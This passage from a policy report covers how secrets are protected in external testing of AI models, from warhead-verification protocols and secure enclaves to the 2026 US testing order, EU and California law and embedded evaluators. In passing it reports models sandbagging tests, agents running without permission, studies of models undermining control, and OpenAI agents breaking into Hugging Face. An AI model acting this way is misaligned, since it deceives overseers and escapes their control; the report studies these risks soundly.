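| A genuine warhead adds | 300 | 700 |
| Inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A dummy adds | 500 | 600 |
| Inspectors see | 1,200 | 900 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see what they would have seen with empty detectors and nothing in the beam. These counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total, here about 32, so 1,200 is far too high to be chance. The size of the variation also reveals nothing about the warhead, because it depends only on the total.

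The host could cheat by choosing starting counts to suit the dummy, in this case 500 and 400. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the test object and which on a warhead they already accept as genuine. A host who has prepared one set for each object gets the wrong pairing half the time, so the chance of escaping detection for five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95%.

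*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on blocks of aluminium and steel. The detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The researchers tested one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not, and found that the method could confirm a match and detect significant differences.

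They also calculated the odds of a host getting away with cheating in a larger inspection, with one genuine warhead and nine dummies. Suppose the host prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the dummies and one to suit the warhead. There is a one in ten chance that the warhead gets its own set, in which case nothing looks wrong. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which an imperfect test might miss 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and further rounds would lower it.

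In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia doubt that the comparison with cryptography goes very far. A computer can repeat a mathematical proof thousands of times, but each warhead measurement may take minutes or hours. A failed test also leaks information. If the beam never comes on, for example, the inspectors see the secret starting counts of 700 and 300. Slight misalignment could leak a little information each time, even when the object passes.

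Their most serious objection is that the method shows only that objects are alike. If every container is empty, they will all match. The inspectors need at least one warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile, and they must keep track of it from then on. A treaty also needs results that other countries can believe, but a mathematical zero-knowledge proof persuades only the person checking it, since the two participants could fake the record together.

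### Fingerprints and enclaves for AI models

When an outside tester evaluates an AI company's model, the company often wants to keep its model weights secret and the tester often wants to keep the test questions secret. A company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them, and some questions about weapons are themselves secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem.

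Cryptographic commitments solve a small part of the problem. A hash function computes a file's digital fingerprint, and for a good function nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. A company can publish the fingerprint of its weights in March and keep the weights secret. If an inspector examines the file in September, a matching fingerprint proves that the company has not changed it. When a secret is easy to guess, such as whether a model passed a test, outsiders could compute the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the secret before computing the fingerprint and reveals the number at the end.

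A commitment stops the company from changing its account later, but somebody still has to see the file to learn anything about it. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this in principle, but they require far too much computing for large models. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less computing, the secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that runs an agreed program on data the machine's operator cannot read. In remote attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that is meant never to leave the chip. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.

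In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a test that works this way. The company and the auditor both confirm that the enclave is running the right software. The company encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall score and signs a public record linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Users can later demand proof that the model answering them is the one in the record.

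The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, freely available model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. The speed fell from 202 tokens a second to 1.84, so an eight-minute job would take 15 hours. Most of the slowdown came from using a general-purpose processor, which ran at only 2.04 tokens a second even without an enclave. Some AI chips now have their own enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

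Making the model fit also required compressing it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the AI chip. An auditor who relied on the compressed version would be certifying a slightly different model from the one people use.

Even a perfect enclave has the same weakness as the warhead comparison. It shows that a particular file got a particular score, but the company may have a more capable model that it never submitted. A smaller problem is that honest companies may need a new test whenever they update the weights, because any update changes the fingerprint.

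#### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip to test GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, on public questions about biology. The trial therefore tested the procedure without risking any real secrets.

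The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own unpublished questions. AVERI, a research institute, used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI tests. Google could not see the model's answers either.

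This was an advance on the 2024 trial, but the secrets were modest because the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small and already more than a year old. The tests also ran in Google's own cloud, so the company being examined operated the machines. Even so, government interest is growing. In March 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, announced that it would use OpenMined's software for its own evaluations.

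### Layers of checks for agreements between states

A treaty on AI would need to cover thousands of chips in many data centres, and some of the owners might be determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to confirm both that the work a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not doing other work in secret. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, in the hope that one layer will catch a cheat who gets past another.

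| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records made by the AI chips | Countries may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Cheats may rely on a few loyal people |
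| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check it |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check declared work by accounting for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares jobs that used 7 million. Inspectors pick some of those jobs at random and repeat parts of them on a secure set of computers. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false job. A secret project could still have used the undeclared 200,000 chip-hours, but that doesn't matter much if a forbidden model would need a million.

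The inspectors learn little from this if the secure computers release only whether the results matched. But rival states would have to trust those computers with each other's most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and the history of warhead inspection supports them. Kütt and Glaser resorted to a chip with about 4,000 transistors to win both sides' trust, while AI work needs many chips with billions of transistors each.

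Some checks avoid the problem by limiting what the machines can do. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Inspectors could let a group of chips, for example 128, communicate freely with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a chatbot for customers, but would be of little use for a large training run. The inspectors would have to visit and monitor the equipment, but would not need to read any code. States may dislike having foreigners so close to sensitive machines, though Baker notes that they accepted this risk in nuclear inspections.

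Few of these methods are ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. But they think cheats could probably get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied need years of development, and existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. They are hopeful mainly because physical inspections, if governments allow them, can often replace missing technology.

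Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that nobody could verify rules on computing in data centres today, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. One of their schemes combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run private computations. They are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI weapons, even after five years.

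Five years seems fast, given that warhead scientists failed to produce an accepted device in thirty. AI has an advantage because cloud customers already pay for enclaves to protect ordinary business data, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve them without a treaty. But enclaves that satisfy a bank may still be too weak for a government that expects a rival's intelligence service to attack them.

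### How secrets can still escape

An enclave's security depends on its hardware. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extract the keys used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could forge proof that a program had run in an enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less of a worry for a company renting space in a well-guarded data centre than for a tester when the company under test owns the machines.

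Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves. This makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. If three types of enclave each have an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, the chance that an attacker can forge all three results is 0.1%. But an attacker can steal the weights if even one enclave is flawed, and the chance of that is 27%.

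Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as the time a computation takes or the power it uses. A tester who times a model's answers may be able to estimate its size, even if the official output is a single score. Designers can make every job take equally long, but this wastes computing time.

Enough permitted answers can also reveal a secret. A yes-or-no question at best halves the possibilities, but 20 well-chosen questions can identify one number among a million. If inspectors could set a new plutonium threshold for every measurement, they would soon know the proportion almost exactly. A treaty therefore has to fix the threshold in advance.

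AI models reveal much more, because they answer in whole paragraphs. In 2024 researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through ordinary queries, for less than $20. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this kind of theft once users can query the model. Testers can reduce the risk by releasing only overall scores, limiting the number of tests or adding random noise, but each makes the results less informative.

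### Questions that nobody can write in advance

An enclave runs a program that both sides have approved, so it suits tests with fixed questions and known answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how this works with OpenMined's software. A researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves or refuses it, and if it is approved, the researcher receives only the answer. A company with something to hide will presumably refuse the most awkward questions.

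An investigation is harder to fit into this pattern, because the tester doesn't know at the start which question will matter. Suppose a model scores surprisingly badly on a hacking test. It may be weak at hacking, the test may be faulty, or the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. The tester can't tell which from the score alone, however securely the enclave produced it, and would want to read the answers, try new questions and perhaps look at how the company trained the model.

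More flexible enclaves may let testers look for signs of deliberate failure without copying a model's weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclaves, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that would let testers record and alter some of the model's internal activity while controls limit what they can take away. But the more freely testers can explore, the harder it is to predict what their results will reveal. If the explanation is in the company's emails or an engineer's memory, the testers will have to read the emails or talk to the engineer, and the company will have to rely on their promise of confidentiality.

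## Government testing of unreleased AI models

Governments have secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that helps them judge unreleased AI models, and they want the freedom to explore those models. A company that gives officials access has to trust them with one of its most valuable secrets. For several years, companies could rely on little more than voluntary agreements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a list of protections but gave companies no way to enforce them.

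### The British and American testing agreements

Britain founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. At a summit that month, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, belongs to the science ministry and can't require companies to hand over their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given the institute early access. But by the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on them.

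The British institute keeps its test methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for them. It publishes selected results without proprietary or sensitive details. Britain has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments use such memoranda when they don't want to create legal obligations. English law still gives a company some protection, because someone who shares a secret in confidence can sue a recipient who misuses it, even without a contract. Britain's public-records law exempts information if releasing it would give the provider grounds for such a suit.

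The American institute, called CAISI for most of its recent history, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST described the agreements in a short announcement, so outsiders know that the companies share models but not exactly what the government promises in return.

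NIST can make a firmer promise of confidentiality if it tests a model under a cooperative research agreement, a type of contract between a federal laboratory and a company. By law, the laboratory cannot disclose trade secrets it receives from the company under the agreement, and it can keep some results of the joint work private for up to five years.

### What the June 2026 order offers

The White House order moved the most important decision from NIST to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under Section 3, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, one whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The director must consult other officials, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, points out that the authority is the director's. The tests and the threshold are classified, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

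There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers might learn from the tests which techniques worry the NSA most. But the secrecy also keeps a developer from checking whether the NSA treated a competitor's model the same way.

A company that has nearly finished a model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as a bank that wants to find flaws in its own systems. The company and the government choose these partners together, and the public gets the model later. Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

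The order makes government access "subject to appropriate" protections, which it lists but does not define:

- Confidentiality and non-disclosure rules restrict what officials may tell others.
- Cybersecurity rules protect the model from outside hackers.
- Insider-risk rules guard against theft by the government's own staff, for example through vetting and access logs.
- Intellectual-property rules protect the company's ownership of its methods.
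- Limits on use restrict what officials may do with the model themselves.

*New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls these protections critical for companies that want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public-records requests. The protections cover most of the ways a recipient can fail a provider. But the order doesn't require officials to return or delete anything after the 30 days, even though a short period of access greatly reduces the risk of a leak.

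In the earlier model, each person with access had a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If ten people in each of the six main offices involved in the order have access for a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. If they have access for only 30 days, it is about 2.4%. The lower figure is realistic for model weights, which nobody can memorise, as long as the government keeps no copy. It is too low for a training method, because officials will still remember the method after their access ends.

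### Whether a company can rely on the order

The order binds federal agencies only as long as the president wants it to, since a president can amend or revoke an executive order without asking Congress. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials, so a company can't sue merely because officials ignored the listed protections. Nearly every modern executive order has such a clause, so it is not a sign of bad faith.

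A company could insist on a separate contract and sue for damages if the government broke it. It might also rely on a 1984 Supreme Court case about Monsanto, which had given the government secret test data on its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had received while a statute expressly promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted without that promise, and the Court did not accept the general Trade Secrets Act as a substitute. A company that shares a model under the 2026 order alone would therefore probably have a weak claim.

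A breach may also be hard to detect. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing for the framework's text, summarises press reports about how the tests are meant to work. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. During the review, the company's employees have only restricted access.

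The logs should help catch someone who copies the weights. But if the government keeps the logs, the company learns of a breach only if the government reports it. SWIFT's overseers, by contrast, work inside the US Treasury and can block a search as it happens. Logs are also little use against an official who learns how a model finds a new kind of software flaw and later uses the idea to break into a foreign network, because the official may never copy a file.

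The criminal penalty for leaking trade secrets is light, so the company's main way to punish a leak is to stop volunteering its models. Events within days of the order made that threat less convincing.

### How officials steered access to models

On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, sent Anthropic a directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used that export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Government agencies chose a group of "trusted partners" to regain access to Mythos 5 first, but did not publish the partners' names or the selection criteria. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

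Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". Ji believes a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

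These restrictions may have been justified. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws is dangerous if attackers can use it, and giving banks and utilities access first gives them time to repair their systems. There is also no public evidence that officials misused anything they learned in tests. But while the administration was asking companies to volunteer their models, it was also showing that it could take a product off the market in an afternoon. A company that suspected a breach of confidentiality would have to consider how the government might treat its next release before withdrawing from testing.

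### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also calls for companies to share information about software flaws. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of fixes. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports. As Protect Democracy notes, the announcement did not identify the companies involved or the terms on which they had joined.

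A list of unfixed flaws is very useful to hackers, and the agencies the Treasury consults include the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks. Since 2017 the government has had a published process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for its own use. The order doesn't state how that process applies to flaws that companies report to the clearinghouse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some reassurance, because it lets the government use information they share under it only for certain purposes, mainly cybersecurity and preventing serious harm.

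But Congress has repeatedly come within days of letting that Act expire, and once let it lapse. A senior official said at the launch that without a renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy also cites questions in the press about how the Treasury would oversee the clearinghouse and pay for its central computer system. A company can't easily judge whether to rely on a promise to guard its most dangerous discoveries when the law behind that promise may expire within months.

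### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete but gave no details. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August, more than a dozen companies sent people to a closed White House meeting to go through the framework. Gao adds that even those present were unsure whether the text was final.

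Only the framework's outline has leaked. It applies to closed models that could threaten national security, but Protect Democracy notes that it apparently doesn't define that standard clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap if the purpose is to find dangerous abilities before criminals do, although voluntary secrecy is of little use for a model its developer plans to give away.

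#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework in August and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It requested the framework's text, terms of participation, participants' names and legal authority, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The government soon sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the result as "very partly" revealing. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

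In a letter dated 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates policy on computer security, withheld all 30 records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which gives a legal ground for withholding each record.

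| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, company secrets |

The government withheld every page, but the index shows that the messages ran from 25 June to 17 September and told companies which partners could have a model before its release. Officials had therefore begun clearing customers five weeks before they finished the framework. They drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had given the National Cyber Director's office.

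#### Reasons for keeping it secret

The government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is believable for the names of the trusted partners, because hackers who wanted an unreleased model would learn which companies had it, and might find a small utility easier to break into than Anthropic. The names are also commercially valuable, because rivals could use them to identify a company's most important customers. A company that shared its customer list in confidence should be pleased that the government defended its secrecy.

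The case for hiding the framework's text is weaker. In August an official said it was unclassified but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order calls for classified tests but not for a classified framework. Under the 2009 classification rules, a senior official can classify a document after someone has requested it, if the government has never officially released it. The government may have done this, or may have decided that the framework's seven pages of procedure reveal more about the tests than outsiders assume. By early November no court had ruled on the government's reasons.

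The 2015 law protects information companies share about cyber threats and defences, but a description of how officials will test models doesn't obviously belong to either category. The exemption for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, so it is harder to apply to a finished text that the government has shown to a dozen companies.

#### The critics' case

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. More than two dozen groups from the left and right then urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

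One concern about secret review rules is fairness. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it can't read, and a customer that doesn't get early access can't find out why. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against an AI company for limiting the use of its technology. Outsiders can't check whether the administration also rewards friends by choosing them as partners.

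Protect Democracy also contrasts the government's silence with what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Researchers trying to prevent a repeat could read those reports, but couldn't find out whether the government tested for the same behaviour.

A more basic problem is that a secret promise can reassure only those who have read it. If the government published the confidentiality terms, every potential provider would know what to expect and outsiders could judge whether officials were keeping their word. The EU-US agreement on the Treasury's access to SWIFT messages has been public since 2010 without revealing whom the Treasury searches for. The government could likewise publish the rules for storage, use and deletion while keeping the tests, thresholds and partners'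 names secret.

### How American public-records law treats company secrets

A company that gives the government a model has to consider whether a journalist or competitor could obtain the test results through a records request. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside. Until 2019, when a company was required to submit information, most courts protected it only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court relaxed this test that year in a case about how much individual shops earned from food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

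Model weights and unpublished training methods clearly pass that test. The government's own conclusions are less certain to pass, because they may not count as information obtained from the company. A report that model X failed a hacking test might contain both the company's secrets and the testers' opinions, and the agency generally has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected material.

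An order that President Reagan signed in 1987 normally requires an agency to notify a company and consider its objections before releasing information the company has marked as confidential. If the agency still wants to release the information, the company can sue to stop it. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in 1979, in a case brought by Chrysler, but held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act. A company therefore has a reasonable chance of preventing an official release, but a much weaker remedy after a leak.

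A judge reviewing an agency's refusal to release records decides the question anew. In one such case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that the agency must justify its refusal and that courts read the exemptions narrowly. The narrow reading is less certain after the food-stamp ruling, in which the Supreme Court called for a "fair reading" instead. Judges also usually defer to officials on national security, which makes Protect Democracy's suit harder to win than the weaknesses in the government's case might suggest.

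A company is safest if it keeps its secrets out of the government's files. The Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. If officials test a model on the company's own computers and take away only the scores, the weights never become a government record. But the company can then watch the tests and learn the government's questions.

These rules do little to stop one government office from sharing a company's secrets with another. The public-records exemption only lets an agency withhold records from the public, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise. For an AI company worried about the White House, the independence of the office that tests its models may matter more than public-records law.

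### The independence of the American testing centre

CAISI's staff cannot fine a company or ban its product, which ought to make them easier for companies to trust, as NASA was for pilots. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

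The critics mainly worry that political staff might soften or suppress results to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, because the centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also seems sensible for national policymakers to hear quickly from those who understand the tests.

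But the arrangement weakens the separation that could make companies more candid. An engineer might hesitate to tell CAISI about a failed experiment if the notes could reach officials who help decide which models the company may release. The report doesn't suggest that any company's secrets have reached officials this way, but because the reporting line is informal, companies have no clear rule about what may be passed on.

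Frequent changes of leadership also make CAISI's promises less credible. The administration appointed a director in April 2026 and fired the appointee within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. In the model of a recipient's incentives, a short-lived recipient had little to lose by breaking its word. None of these directors stayed long enough to vouch for what would happen to an AI model's test results a year later, even if they were all scrupulous.

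The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Companies may prefer not to have the reports published, since a failure could embarrass them. But without the reports, everyone else loses one of the few ways to judge whether confidential testing finds anything, and political interference is harder to notice.

### Legal protection in Europe and California

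Europe and California have put confidentiality into laws that a single official can't withdraw. In return, their governments can demand information and punish companies that refuse, which the American framework does not formally allow.

| Arrangement | Can the recipient punish the company? | Remedy if it breaks confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Not under the order, but other offices have export controls | None under the order; a contract might provide one |
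| British institute | No | A suit for breach of confidence |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines and limits on sales | A suit for damages against the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the attorney general | The Act provides none |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. A deletion rule is the most obvious thing missing from the American order. Such a rule might also have helped the American chemical plants whose security plans stayed online after the government lost the power to demand them.

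Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model through an online connection or by other means, including access to source code, and appoint outside experts to help. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

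A provider can also take the Commission to court, and an older case shows that such a suit can succeed. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal business practices. The Commission gave Roche copies that allowed the company to identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself after they questioned her. In 1985 the EU's highest court held the Commission liable for failing to protect its source, but awarded only half the damages because it found Adams partly responsible.

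The case shows that a European court will enforce a promise of confidentiality against the Commission. But this may help little, since the judgment came more than a decade after the disclosure. A company whose weights had leaked would face the same delay and would have to prove which of several recipients leaked them.

Article 78 doesn't give a company originator control, either. The Commission and national authorities can exchange information and share it with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements, so a company's secret may reach people it never chose to trust. Companies may also be less candid with the Commission because it can fine them, as pilots were with the FAA because it had power over their licences.

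#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on reports than on tests, and the state doesn't receive model weights that could be leaked or stolen from it. Large AI developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain in general terms why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

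Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Such models may never be released, so pre-release tests can miss these risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts all these reports from the state's public-records rules, and the office is due to publish an anonymised account of incidents each year from 2027. Because there are only a few large developers, readers may still guess which company an incident involved.

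California's promise of confidentiality is limited, because state officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but they don't need the company's consent. A company that trusts California but distrusts the White House can't be sure its report will stay with the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a developer, but the law sets no comparable penalty for an official who mishandles a report.

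SB 53 also limits how far a company can use confidentiality to silence its staff. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks may report the company's conduct to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company may not retaliate against them, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. This gives the state a way to learn about a test that a company concealed or ran badly, without stationing an inspector at the company. The law doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers, and it may not cover someone who works on an unrelated product, even if they saw the same evidence.

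## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

California relies on employees to report safety tests that their company concealed or ran badly. An outside evaluator working inside the company might notice such a problem even if no employee reports it. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were allowing these embedded evaluators, on rather different terms.

An embedded evaluator promises to keep the company's secrets and to tell the public the truth about what it finds. These promises conflict when the evaluator can't explain an alarming finding without revealing a secret. Silence can also mislead, because people who know the evaluator has seen the evidence may assume it would have spoken up if anything were wrong.

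*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why Anthropic wants evaluators to study the evidence inside the company and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety itself, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already tried a weaker version with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly do this on a small scale but could not make such operations hard to stop.

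The companies could remove any private information about themselves from that report, but they had no right to approve it as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public finding out.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. The six-person team received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

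On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models.

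| Arrangement | Access | What the company may remove | Other influence on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and private data | Any private information | Could withdraw silently |
| Anthropic and METR, October | Similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions | No veto |
| OpenAI and four assessors, November | An agreed scope for each | Confidential information | Can ask for a delay |

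OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). This delay makes sense when an assessor finds a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. But some findings have no quick fix. If an assessor concludes that the company tests its models badly, delaying publication protects nobody and may let the company release another model first.

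OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought its terms clearly broke that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed.

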